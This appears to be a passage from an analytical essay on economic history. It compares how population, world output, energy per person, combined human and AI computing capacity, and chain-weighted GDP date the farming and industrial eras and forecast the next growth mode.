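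In whole countries, too, energy use per person has grown more slowly than output per person. Ruggeri's figures put North American energy use at about 98,000 kilocalories per person per day in 1900 and 179,000 in 1960. Cook estimated 230,000 around 1970, Morris has the same figure for the United States in 2000, and Malanima has 200,000 for the United States and Canada in 2016. The estimates aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest little growth after about 1970. At the usual 2% a year, American output per person would have risen about 2.5-fold between 1970 and 2016.

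The growth-rate rule, applied to energy per person at the frontier, would thus end the industrial era around 1970. More likely, energy stopped being a good measure of what Americans could do. They got more out of each unit of energy, and their spending shifted towards services that need less of it. They also imported more goods made with energy used abroad, so some of the levelling-off reflects where production takes place.

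Energy use per person has kept rising worldwide because poorer countries still use far less than richer ones. Ruggeri's and Malanima's figures imply that it grew from about 19,000 kilocalories a day in 1900 to 35,000 in 1960 and 57,000 in 2016, with a doubling time of 68 years in the first period and 79 years in the second.

The International Energy Agency estimated that world energy demand grew by 2.2% in 2024, compared with an average of 1.3% a year over the previous decade. Energy use would double in 32 years at 2.2% a year and in 54 years at 1.3%. Both rates are well below the pace of the 1950s.

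## Information-processing capacity

Much of the work in rich countries now consists of handling information, and the energy it takes is a poor guide to how much gets done. Information technology has three separate functions: storing information, communicating it, and computing new information from it. Writing mainly improved storage and the telegraph improved communication, but neither performed computation, which is the only one of the three that counts as information-processing capacity in the strict sense. The three have grown at different speeds and times, so the dates drawn from a series that combines them depend on how it weights them.

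### Morris's score for literacy and media

In the same work as his energy estimates, Morris scores information technology over five thousand years with a simple formula:

score = literacy points × multiplier for the medium

Morris gives 0.5 points for each 1% of adult men who can read and write connected prose or do comparable mathematics, 0.25 for each 1% with medium skills, and 0.15 for each 1% with basic skills. He adds a score for women, estimated as a fraction of the men's. He multiplies the total by 2.5 for the electronic media of 2000, 0.05 for the electrical media of 1900, and 0.01 for everything earlier. The table gives his Western scores, with literacy points and doubling times calculated from them.

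| Year | Literacy points | Multiplier | Score | Doubling time over the previous century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 310 years |
| 1600 | 7 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 206 years |
| 1700 | 14 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 100 years |
| 1800 | 29 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 95 years |
| 1900 | 64 | 0.05 | 3.19 | 29 years |
| 2000 | 100 | 2.5 | 250 | 16 years |

The acceleration after 1600 comes from literacy, and most of the later acceleration from the multipliers. Between 1900 and 2000, literacy points rose by just over half, while the multiplier rose fiftyfold. Morris knew of no earlier attempt to measure that increase, and he based the figure of 50 on his impression from reading histories of the media. If the true figure were 500, the score would have doubled every 10 years instead of every 16.

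Whether printing started an era also depends on the multipliers. Morris gives printing no multiplier of its own, because he thinks it mostly made written material cheaper and more plentiful. He tries doubling the Western scores for 1500–1800 to allow for it, and finds that this barely changes his graphs. Leaving out the allowance is therefore reasonable for his overall index, in which all scores before 1900 are tiny, but not for dating eras, which depends on ratios. With the allowance, the doubling time for the fifteenth century falls from 310 years to 76, and a boundary appears around the time of Gutenberg.

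Morris gives purely oral cultures a score of zero. He reasons that human brains are the same everywhere, so speech and memory cancel out when he compares East with West. But they don't cancel out in comparisons between periods. The score rises from zero with the first scribes, around 3300 BC in Mesopotamia and 1300 BC in China, although people already processed information through speech and memory.

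### Four growth rates from 1986 to 2007

Hilbert and López (2011), in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, measured these three capacities separately, tracking 60 analogue and digital technologies from 1986 to 2007. They measured storage and communication in bytes after the best available compression, so that a wasteful format doesn't count as extra information. For computing, they counted the instructions per second that general-purpose computers could carry out. The doubling times and total increases below are calculated from their growth rates.

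| Capacity | Growth (% a year) | Doubling time | Increase over 21 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computing | 58 | 18 months | 15,000-fold |
| Two-way telecommunication | 28 | 34 months | 180-fold |
| Storage | 23 | 40 months | 77-fold |
| Broadcasting | 6 | 12 years | 3.4-fold |

Morris's fiftyfold increase for the twentieth century looks far too small compared with the first three rows, and it would need to be even larger if computing had much weight in his score.

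The crossover rule is easy to apply to two of these series, because Hilbert and López separate digital from analogue technology. Digital overtook analogue around 1990 in telecommunication and in the early 2000s in storage. These dates mark when the technology changed, but not when growth sped up.

The figures also mix capacity with use. López and Hilbert (2012), in *Methodological and Statistical Background on The World's Technological Capacity*, explain that they counted storage and computing at the installed equipment's maximum capacity, even if it sat idle, but counted communication only when people sent something.

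William Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) covers a much longer period. It estimates that computing performance has improved by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion since people calculated by hand, depending on the measure, or 41 to 46 doublings. Improvement sped up around the Second World War, when electronic machines began to replace mechanical ones. If nearly all the improvement came in the six decades after 1945, performance doubled every 16 to 18 months, in line with Hilbert and López's figure for total computing.

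Machine computing entered a new mode in the 1940s by the growth-rate rule. Nordhaus's series tracks the performance and cost of computing rather than the total amount in the world, but the growth rate of that total should have changed at about the same time, since hardly any electronic computers existed before the war.

### The stock of AI chips

Hilbert and López's series ends before the boom in AI chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates how many of these chips exist, measured in H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts other chips into H100-equivalents by comparing the peak number of 8-bit operations each can perform per second, so a Google chip that can perform 2.3 times as many as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100s.

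Chip companies rarely disclose how many chips they sell, so most of the numbers are indirect estimates. In its *Methodology*, Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales by dividing the revenue from each type of chip by the chip's estimated price. It estimates that Nvidia had sold 2.5 million Blackwell chips by October 2025, whereas Nvidia's chief executive put the number at 3 million. Most of Epoch AI's estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5.

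Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. Some of those were still waiting for installation, and around 16 million were running if installation takes three months. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, so the running chips could perform:

16 million × 2 × 10^15 = 3.2 × 10^22 operations per second

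The total stock of AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. The stock can grow faster than sales only while it is small compared with recent sales, so its growth should slow towards the sales rate unless sales growth speeds up again.

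Either pace is at least twice as fast as the 18-month doubling of 1986–2007, so there may be a further boundary within machine computing. If the capacity of general-purpose computers had kept growing at 58% a year after 2007, they could have carried out about 2.4 × 10^22 instructions per second by the end of 2025, slightly less than the AI chips. The comparison is loose, because an instruction is not the same amount of work as an 8-bit operation, but it suggests that AI chips became the larger part of the world's computing only around 2025.

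### Adding brains to machines

A count of machines alone leaves out nearly all the information processing in history. To include the rest, one needs a figure for the brain. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, looks at what neurons and synapses do and arrives at a range of roughly 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. Carlsmith thinks 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. The total is then:

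capacity = population × operations per brain + installed compute

If each of the world's 8.3 billion human brains performs 10^15 operations per second, together they perform 8.3 × 10^24, about 260 times as many as the AI chips could at the end of 2025. The chips' capacity then equaled that of 32 million brains. It would equal that of 3.2 billion brains if each performed 10^13 operations per second, and 320,000 if each performed 10^17.

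The next table shows when machines would overtake brains at three growth rates: those of the stock of AI chips since 2022, new AI chips since 2024, and general-purpose computing from 1986 to 2007. Population grows by 0.83% a year in each case.

| Operations per brain | Machines grow 3.3-fold a year | 2.5-fold a year | 1.58-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | late 2026 | early 2027 | 2028 |
| 10^15 | 2030 | early 2032 | 2038 |
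| 10^17 | 2034 | early 2037 | 2048 |

At 2.5-fold growth a year, each tenfold increase in the brain estimate delays the crossover by two and a half years, so a 10,000-fold range in the estimate changes the date by only ten years. Errors in the chip count matter much less. If Epoch AI's total is wrong by a factor of 1.5, the date moves by about five months. Including general-purpose computers at their extrapolated level would bring the date forward by about seven months.

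Until shortly before the crossover, the combined series is almost indistinguishable from population. It has the same farming boundary, with all the same doubts about its date, and the same peak in growth in 1963. (Hanson's earliest mode, the growth of animal brains, would fit more naturally into this series than into one for output.) The change then comes very suddenly, as the middle estimate of 10^15 with 2.5-fold growth shows:

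| End of year | Machines' share of the total | Doubling time of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.4% | 59 years |
| 2026 | 0.9% | 41 years |
| 2028 | 6% | 12 years |
| 2030 | 27% | 2.8 years |
| 2032 | 69% | 1.1 years |

On these assumptions the total is now growing about twice as fast as population. Its growth rate would not exceed the record growth rate that population reached in 1963 until mid-2027, and a careful user of the growth-rate rule would probably wait until then. In that case the two dating rules would give dates less than five years apart, compared with more than a century in the two-sector example with a doubling time of 20 years.

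The weak point of the 2032 date is its assumption of constant growth. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion in 2026, nearly 1% of gross world product. Spending has been rising by about 70% a year, and five more years at that rate would bring it to $14 trillion, more than a tenth of current gross world product. Epoch AI doubts that such growth can last unless AI itself speeds up the economy, so the 2032 date partly assumes the economic change it might be used to predict. If spending instead stayed at its 2026 level and chip performance per dollar kept improving by 30% a year, machines would overtake brains around 2040 on the middle estimate.

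A different method gives some support to the middle estimate for a brain. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, use projected shipments of memory chips for 2025–2027 to estimate how many AI agents the resulting hardware could run at once, where an agent is one continuously running session of a model. With today's most capable models, it could run about 33 million to 170 million agents. Because they wouldn't stop for nights or weekends, these agents could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. If chip production grows 2.5-fold a year over the period, each agent could use between 1.5 × 10^15 and 8 × 10^15 operations per second, slightly more than the middle estimate for a brain.

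The same hardware could run 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open model, with about 10^14 operations each. The comparison covers only working hours. Li and Bye note that agents can work much faster than people and that the quality of their work varies, so the match is not a measurement of the brain.

### Fast computing without faster growth

One objection to dating eras by information-processing capacity is that computing capacity has doubled every year and a half for decades, and growth in world output did not speed up. General-purpose computing capacity grew 15,000-fold between 1986 and 2007, while gross world product roughly doubled.

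*Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, recounts that the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that the law of accelerating returns would let the American economy grow by more than 3.5% a year. Between 2002 and 2024, growth exceeded that rate only in 2004, during the housing boom, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil later explained that official output leaves out most of the value of free digital services. FAI finds it more natural to suppose that extra computing is worth less and less. If each tenfold increase in computing adds the same fixed amount of value, exponential growth in computing adds only a small, constant amount of value each year.

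Another answer to the objection is that, on the middle estimate, the combined capacity of brains and machines grew hardly any faster than population, so there was no acceleration for output to follow. On that estimate, all the general-purpose computers of 2007 together matched 6,400 brains, while the world had added more than a billion actual brains since 1986. The objection therefore has little force against a series that includes brains, although it still defeats one that counts only machines.

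This answer is harder to defend with the low estimate of 10^13 operations per brain. On that estimate, machines already supplied more than a quarter of the total at the end of 2025, and the total was doubling every two years, while gross world product was growing at only about 3% a year. Either 10^13 is too low, or the software to make full use of the chips doesn't exist yet, or output lags well behind capacity. Fast growth in compute could still be an early sign of a change in output, but the past 40 years show that it isn't sufficient evidence of one.

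Equating the computers of 2007 with 6,400 people is also misleading, because those computers ran the world's banks, airlines and telephone networks, which 6,400 people could not have done. Brains and computers are good at different things. A brain may need 10^15 operations per second to recognise a face, but a person can do perhaps one step of arithmetic per second. At that rate, three billion people perform three billion operations per second, and extending Hilbert and López's growth rate backwards suggests that machines passed that level around 1960. Machines are still some years from overtaking people if the count includes everything a brain does.

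Adding human and machine computation together makes sense only if they are substitutes. For most of the computer age they were closer to complements, as better farming and industry were in Hanson's CES model, because people had to decide what the machines should calculate. AI agents that do whole jobs make the addition more reasonable now than it was in 2007. But the combined series can't show when this changed, because it counts every operation equally, whatever the machine can do with it.

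### What a count of operations leaves out

Even as a measure of hardware, peak operations per second can mislead, because an AI chip often waits for data from memory or other chips, and a faster processor doesn't shorten the wait. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, therefore compares chips by their memory and communication between chips as well as their speed. The choice of measure substantially changes the growth rate. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in a year by this kind of index, while 8-bit operations rose 2.6-fold. These rates imply doubling times of five and a half months and nearly nine months.

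Software is a larger omission. Better algorithms let the same chips do more, and researchers allow for this with effective compute:

effective compute = installed compute × algorithmic efficiency

Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. With hardware growing 2.5-fold a year, effective compute would grow 15-fold a year and double about every three months. A raw count of operations excludes the contribution from algorithms, which is about two-thirds of the growth on this estimate.

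Carlsmith's 10^15 already assumes software good enough to match a brain, so multiplying the chips by six each year for software gains would count software twice. It would bring the middle crossover forward from 2032 to the start of 2028. The crossover does depend on how far the software of 2025 fell short of that assumption. If it needed 1,000 times as many operations as a brain, and efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, effective compute would match that of brains in 2030. Nobody has measured the shortfall, and it surely differs between tasks. Software already needs fewer operations than a brain for some tasks, and always has for arithmetic.

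Efficiency gains are also harder to measure than chip sales. A new method may save a lot of computation in training a large model but very little in training a small one, or it may help with code but not with robotics. A single growth rate for algorithmic efficiency is therefore an average over the tasks researchers tested, much as a growth rate for output depends on which goods statisticians include.

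One alternative is to measure models directly. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, publishes the company's own figures in reply to a similar curve from its rival OpenAI. Loss reflects hardware and algorithms together, so there is no need to estimate them separately. However, it leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. It also falls towards a floor instead of multiplying, so it has no doubling time to compare with those of population or output.

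## The same history dated by each series

The five quantities divide the same past into different eras and give different pictures of the present. The table compares them, with separate rows for world and frontier output per person, and for computing with and without human brains. Under the growth-rate rule, only lasting departures count. "No split" marks cells that would need separate figures for an old and a new part of the quantity. The dates of 2027 and 2032 depend on the middle estimate for a brain and 2.5-fold yearly growth in machine capacity.

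| Series | Growth modes | Boundaries, growth-rate rule | Boundaries, crossover rule | Doubling time in each period | Present growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 2, then a surge | 5000 BC, AD 1700 | no split | 200,000 years, 1,000 years, 36 years at the fastest | slowing |
| Gross world product (Hanson) | 3 or 4 | 11,600 or 7900 BC, AD 1500 or 1540 | 4700 or 4856 BC, AD 1903 or 2020 | about 225,000 years, 900 years, 15 or 6.3 years | slowing |
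| Output per person, world | 1 | AD 1820 | no split | almost flat, then 53 years | roughly steady |
| Output per person, frontier | 1 clear mode | AD 1700, 1870 | no split | 350, 150 and 35 years | steady |
| Energy per person, West | 2 | AD 1800 | around AD 1900 | 4,000 years, 77 years | flat since about 1970 |
| Brains and machines | as population, plus 1 starting | as population, plus 2027 | 2032 | as population, then 9 months | speeding up |
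| Machines alone | 1 or 2 | 1940s | about 2025 (AI chips) | 18 months, then 7 to 9 months | faster than before 2007 |

Population now takes 84 years to double. The United Nations' *World Economic Situation and Prospects as of mid-2026* (2026) forecasts growth in world output of 2.5% in 2026 and 2.8% in 2027. At those rates, output would double in 28 and 25 years respectively, compared with 14 years in 1950–1973. The industrial era is therefore fading if dated by population or output, midway through if dated by frontier income, and about to end if dated by computation.

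Applying the growth-rate rule still requires judgement. In Kremer's figures, population grew about nine times as fast between 25,000 and 10,000 BC as it had before. Applied strictly, the rule would put the first boundary at 25,000 BC, long before farming began. The table uses 5000 BC instead because growth rose 13-fold then, the largest jump in the series.

### Farming: which series moved first

Even the start of farming has no single date. People in the Middle East were probably planting gardens by 20,000 BC, Morris writes, but archaeologists have found no domesticated seeds there from before about 9000 BC. Wild cereals drop their seeds when ripe. Roughly one plant in a million has a mutation that keeps the seeds on the stem, where harvesters can collect and replant them. Experiments suggest that such plants should take over a cultivated field within one to three centuries, but the process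 required a stable climate, which came only after 9650 BC, and then took another 3,000 years.

Other regions followed much later. Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions*, date the domestication of millet in China to about 8300–6700 BC, the arrival of farming in the Nile Valley to about 5500 BC, and large-scale farming in the Baltic to about 2000 BC. *Ten Thousand Years of Prehistory* places the beginnings of lasting settlement, farming, cities and states between 13,000 and 3000 BC. A world series adds these local changes together, so it would bend slowly even if each region had changed abruptly.

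| Change | Place | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| Men's average height starts to fall | Levant | 18,000 BC |
| Population growth reaches about 0.04% a year (radiocarbon) | several continents | 10,000 BC |
| First domesticated cereals | Middle East | 9000 BC |
| Energy capture speeds up (Morris) | Middle East | 6000 BC |
| Population growth speeds up (Kremer) | World | 5000 BC |
| Average height reaches its lowest point | seven regions combined | 6000–4000 BC |

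Population growth sped up before growth in energy capture if the radiocarbon estimates are right, and after it if Kremer's are. Neither order is certain, because Kremer's early figures are mostly guesses and Morris chose his energy figures partly so that growth would speed up. Morris's date of 6000 BC has a physical cause, since farmers had learned to harness cattle to ploughs by about 6300 BC. But a plough raises energy per person only until population catches up.

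Following a single region avoids mixing places that changed at different times. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (Parkinson, Stoddart and colleagues, 2023) combines 5,263 radiocarbon dates from Italy and the surrounding islands with height estimates for 361 people. Farming arrived around 6150 BC. The estimated population began to rise at about the same time, peaked around 5550 BC and then declined for a thousand years. Average height had been falling slowly since the Ice Age. It started to fall faster around 7000 BC, about nine centuries before the first farms, and reached its lowest point around 4550 BC.

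In this region, height changed first, and population changed along with farming. The match between population and farming is less informative than it looks, because settled villages may leave more datable material per person than foragers' camps. Farming also came to Italy from elsewhere, partly with migrants, so the order may have been different in the places where farming was invented.

### What early farmers' skeletons show

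Bones are the nearest thing to evidence on living standards before writing. In the standard account, given in DeLong's economic history course notes, *WEEK 2* (2026), people who took up farming became shorter, sicker and more unequal. A systematic review cited in *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* found declining height in 14 analyses, covering populations in Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas.

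The timing fits farming less well. Stock and colleagues measured 3,507 skeletons from 366 sites and found that people were already getting shorter and lighter between about 18,000 and 13,000 BC. A second drop came around 6000–5000 BC. In the Levant, where farming began earliest, men's height fell before farming was fully established and then stayed about the same for 6,000 years. Men's height also stayed fairly stable in China, another region where people domesticated their own crops.

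Central Europe looks more like the standard account. In *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016) studied 407 skeletons from central and south-eastern Europe and described stunted growth among early farmers, followed by 6,000 years of gradual recovery.

But height depends on genes as well as food. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* used ancient DNA to predict people's height from their genes alone. European foragers had genes for tallness, and predicted height fell sharply when farming arrived. Some of the drop in Europe therefore reflects a change in who lived there rather than worse food or more disease. Later gains are ambiguous too, because Stock and colleagues find that height rose in central and northern Europe at about the time when natural selection was spreading the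 ability to digest milk.

Skeletons count against any large, lasting rise in living standards, though they can't supply the missing early part of the series for output per person. Morris writes that domesticated cereals often yield twice as many calories as wild ones for the same labour, and his figures for Western energy capture rise by 40% between 10,000 and 6000 BC. Over the same period, average height fell gradually towards its lowest point. Malthus would predict roughly this for food, though people could still have gained better houses and tools.

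### Industry: which series moved first

The evidence for industry is much better, and most of the order is clearer.

| Change | Place | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of population and GWP first rises | World | 1500 |
| Productivity starts to grow (Bouscasse and colleagues) | England | 1600 |
| Population growth rises for good | World | 1700 |
| Population and output per person rise together (Broadberry) | Britain | after 1700 |
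| Energy per person takes off (Morris) | West | 1800 |
| Output per person takes off | World | 1820 |
| Fossil fuels supply more than half of energy | World | shortly before 1900 |

World population rose well before world output per person, and GWP has an early date only because population does. This order is firm even though the population figures are uncertain. In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel points out that as late as the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time still differed by up to 15%. But he is fairly confident that there was far more growth between 1500 and 1800 than between 1200 and 1500.

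The rise after 1500 may have had nothing to do with industry. Garfinkel notes that many historians credit it largely to the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas, which he calls a fluke. If he is right, the first series to rise did so because of a one-off gain in food, and the slower growth of the seventeenth century is less puzzling. 1700 would then be a better date than 1500 for the start of industrial growth.

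The starting date for English productivity can't be placed firmly before or after the one for world population. The most likely date falls between the two candidate dates for population, and it is uncertain by decades.

Coal is harder to date because people used it long before it transformed the economy. Garfinkel summarises an account by the economic historian Robert Allen in which expanding trade first made English wages unusually high. England also had cheap coal, which people were already burning in place of wood. In this account, high wages and cheap coal together made it profitable to develop labour-saving machines, which made growth self-sustaining in the nineteenth century.

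Morris's figures fit that sequence. Fossil fuels supplied about 7,000 of the 38,000 kilocalories that each person in the Western core captured daily in 1800, or 18%. Garfinkel concludes that coal can't explain the faster growth of 1500–1800. Christiano doubts that fossil fuels explain the later acceleration either, because the dates match poorly and many industries sped up without them. Both points weaken energy as a marker for the start of the industrial era. Energy is a better marker of when the new economy became dominant. The world date, shortly before 1900, is close to the 1903 crossover in Hanson's sum of exponentials and doesn't support the CES date of 2020.

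If a new growth mode starts small inside the old economy, something should already have been growing at the new rate before the whole economy did. Hanson suggests that science was growing this way. The number of scientific journals doubled about every 30 years from 1650 to 1750 and every 15 years after that, while GWP in 1750 still took about a century to double. Journals store and communicate information, so this gives some support to the idea that information sped up first. However, as Hanson says, many things grow faster than the economy for a while, and almost all of them slow down. No one in 1750 could have known that journals would be an exception.

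### Hanson's rule applied to the other series

If the next jump in speed matches the last one, as in Hanson's forecast, and the last two doubling times were D₁ and D₂, the next doubling time is:

D₃ = D₂ × (D₂/D₁) = D₂²/D₁

The forecast is proportional to the square of the present doubling time, so halving that time cuts the forecast to a quarter. Hanson's two estimates for industry, 15 years and 6.3 years, therefore give very different forecasts. The last column of the table uses his further assumption that a mode lasts for as many doublings as the one before.

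| Series | D₁ (years) | D₂ (years) | Next doubling time | Next transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GWP, CES model | 909 | 6.3 | 2.3 weeks | overdue |
| GWP, round figures | 900 | 15 | 3 months | overdue |
| Population | 900 to 1,000 | 36 | 1.3 to 1.4 years | at 36 billion people |
| Output per person, world | 1,400, 4,300 or no growth | 53 | 2 years, 8 months or no answer | about 1840 |
| Output per person, frontier | 350 | 35 | 3.5 years | no clear start to count from |
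| Energy per person, West | 4,000 or no growth | 77 | 1.5 years or no answer | about 2025, or never |

The forecast is biologically impossible for population. AI Impacts notes that doubling times much shorter than 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in fertility. About a quarter of all people are women of childbearing age. If each had a baby every year and nobody died, population would grow by 25% a year and still take three years to double. The forecast's timing also fails, because population doubled 6.4 times between 5000 BC and 1500, and the same number of doublings after 1500 would take it to 36 billion, more than three times the projected peak.

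For world output per person, the answer depends on a growth rate too small to measure. Maddison's figures imply a doubling time of 1,400 years if the earlier period is 1000–1820 and 4,300 years if it is AD 1–1700. Income fell between AD 1 and 1000, so the rule gives no answer for that period. Counting doublings absurdly puts the next mode before 1847, because income rose by only 32% between AD 1 and 1700 and the industrial mode matched that rise within about 20 years of 1820.

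Western energy capture doubled 2.9 times between 10,000 BC and 1800, and 2.6 times between 1800 and 2000. At the same pace, it would have matched the earlier 2.9 doublings in about 2025. But American energy use per person has hardly grown since 1970, so the doublings may have stopped for good. And if Malanima is right that farming societies all used about the same energy per person, there is no earlier growth rate to compare with the modern one.

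The combined series for brains and machines is the only one in which a jump of the expected size may already have begun. Going from the population's current doubling time of 84 years to the machines' 9 months would be a 110-fold speedup, within Hanson's range of 60 to 250. These doubling times describe two parts of the series, though, and the total won't grow at the machines' pace unless spending on chips keeps rising for years.

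Only GWP gives Hanson's rule both two earlier jumps and a forecast that isn't plainly absurd. *A note on historical economic growth* finds no strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a regular pattern, though it accepts the extrapolation as a reasonable best guess. In Hanson's illustration, the next transition becomes noticeable in 2041 and leads to an economy that doubles every 2.3 weeks. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040. Roodman adds that repeating the rule would bring another revolution within days of that one, after which the economy would double in seconds. A sequence of separate modes would then lead to much the same explosion as Roodman's continuous curve.

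A weaker form of extrapolation uses only the frequency of jumps. Christiano argues that the waiting time should depend on the current doubling time, not on the calendar. Hanson's CES model has two jumps in 16.5 doublings of GWP, or about one every eight doublings. At the present 28 years per doubling, the average wait would be about 230 years. The same calculation for population gives one jump every 5.7 doublings and a wait of about 480 years, if population kept growing at today's rate. Counting calendar years instead would give one jump per million years, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of another in the next century. The choice between years and doublings therefore changes the estimate far more than the choice between population and output.

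### Quantity, curve, rule and data

Disagreements over dates have several sources, and changing one source at a time gives an estimate of its effect. The fitted curve and the dating rule need separate rows because a historian can apply either rule to the same curve.

| What changes | Shift in the farming boundary | Shift in the industrial boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 1,000 years, or no boundary | up to 320 years |
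| Fitted curve (Hanson's two models) | 160 to 3,700 years | 40 to 120 years |
| Dating rule | 3,000 to 6,900 years | 400 to 480 years |
| Errors in the data | 3,000 to 5,000 years or more | about 100 years |

The date of the industrial boundary depends most on the dating rule, which shifts it by four to five centuries in both of Hanson's models. The choice of quantity has the next largest effect, about three centuries, because GWP changes pace around 1500 and world output per person in 1820. The figure for data errors comes from the dispute between Broadberry and Goldstone over British farm output.

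The dating rule and the data affect the date of the farming boundary about equally. Deevey's population estimates put the boundary 3,000 years earlier than Kremer's do, and radiocarbon data put it about 5,000 years earlier. Switching between population and energy capture moves the boundary by only 1,000 years, but using output per person removes it.

These comparisons cover only Hanson's two curves, since Roodman's curve has no boundaries to shift. With accelerating curves like Roodman's, the choice of quantity can make little difference to the projected date. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette (2000) fitted the same type of curve to population and economic output, and both pointed to a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. Von Foerster's curve, fitted to population alone, had pointed to 2026, so the choice of curve moved the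 date by 26 years, more than the choice of quantity did.

That agreement didn't make the population forecast any better. In an interview for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen points out that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. Better population estimates for the distant past would not have revealed that.

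The choice of quantity affects forecasts of the next mode more than it affects past dates. With Hanson's rule and the CES curve, changing the quantity can change the forecast doubling time from two weeks to 3.5 years, or leave no forecast. Keeping GWP and changing only the curve, from the CES model to the sum of exponentials, gives doubling times from 0.05 to 4 years, nearly as wide a range.

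## How inflation-adjusted output can miss a change of mode

Hanson and Roodman both base their forecasts on gross world product. They assume that if the world's productive ability grew faster, measured output would too. That depends on how statisticians combine thousands of different goods into one number, and the standard method can hide a very large change.

### Adding computers to oranges

Total spending rises with prices as well as quantities, while real output should rise only with quantities. Different goods have no common unit, so statisticians weight each one by what people spend on it:

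growth of real output = Σ (share of spending × growth in quantity)

The sum runs over all goods. If computers account for 20% of spending and their production rises by 10%, they add 2 percentage points to growth. Chain-weighting calculates each year's growth from the spending shares at the time, then multiplies the yearly growth factors together. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, explains that the United States adopted the method in 1996. Its statisticians calculate each year's growth twice, once at the previous year's prices and once at the current year's, and take the geometric mean of the two. The formula above is a close approximation.

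The San Francisco Fed's *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data* (2002) illustrates this with an economy that makes only computers and oranges. People start by spending equally on both. Each year, computer production rises by 50% and the price of a computer halves, while the output and price of oranges stay the same. Spending on computers then falls by a quarter each year, since 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

| Year | Computers made (year 0 = 1) | Computers' share of spending | Growth, chain-weighted | Growth at year-0 prices |
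|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 19% | 9.6% | 44% |
| 10 | 58 | 5% | 2.7% | 49% |
| 20 | 3,325 | 0.3% | 0.2% | 50% |

(The chain-weighted column uses the shares at the start of each year. Averaging them with the shares at the end would lower it somewhat.)

Computer production never slows, yet measured growth falls from 25% a year to almost nothing. Computers count for less and less in the measure because their price falls faster than their quantity rises, which shrinks their share of spending. If the price fell by a third each year instead of a half, spending on computers would hold steady and growth would stay at 25%. If it fell by only a fifth, computers would come to account for nearly all spending and growth would approach 50%. The result depends on whether people buy many more computers as they get cheaper or soon have enough.

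The crossover rule also misses the change of mode in this economy. Computers start with half of all spending and their share then falls, so the new sector never overtakes the old one. Comparing the two sectors' real output doesn't help, because chain-weighted parts don't add up to the chain-weighted total. Whelan gives the example of someone who subtracts real computer output from real American output and concludes that the rest of the economy grew by only 2.1% a year in 1996–98. The subtraction alone makes that figure too low.

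### When real output behaves as a quantity

Philip Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that real output is a coherent quantity only if everyone has the same preferences and those preferences are homothetic. Preferences are homothetic if, at given prices, people divide their spending in the same proportions however rich they are.

Under these conditions, one utility function *U* ranks everybody's consumption, and it can be scaled so that doubling every quantity doubles *U*. Let *xᵢ* be the quantity of good *i*, *gᵢ* its growth rate and *Uᵢ* its marginal utility, the extra utility from one more unit. Shoppers buy each good until its price is in line with its marginal utility, so good *i*'s share of spending is *Uᵢxᵢ*/*U*. Putting that into the formula for growth gives:

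Σ (Uᵢxᵢ/U) × gᵢ = growth of U

Real output then rises exactly when people's consumption gets better. It also depends only on what they consume now, not on the order in which the goods became available.

Neither condition holds in practice. A billionaire spends a much smaller share on basic calories than someone who is starving. When the conditions fail, real output depends on the path an economy takes as well as where it ends up, so prosperity can return to its starting point while measured output does not. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth gives an extreme example in *Some Unorthodox Ways To Achieve High GDP Growth*. People buy ten units of a $1 good and one unit of a $10 good, then switch to one unit of the cheap good and ten of the expensive one, which raises output 5.05-fold. The two prices then swap, people switch to the good that is now expensive, which raises output 5.05-fold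 again, and the prices swap back. Everything is now as it was at the start, but chain-weighted output is 25.5 times as high.

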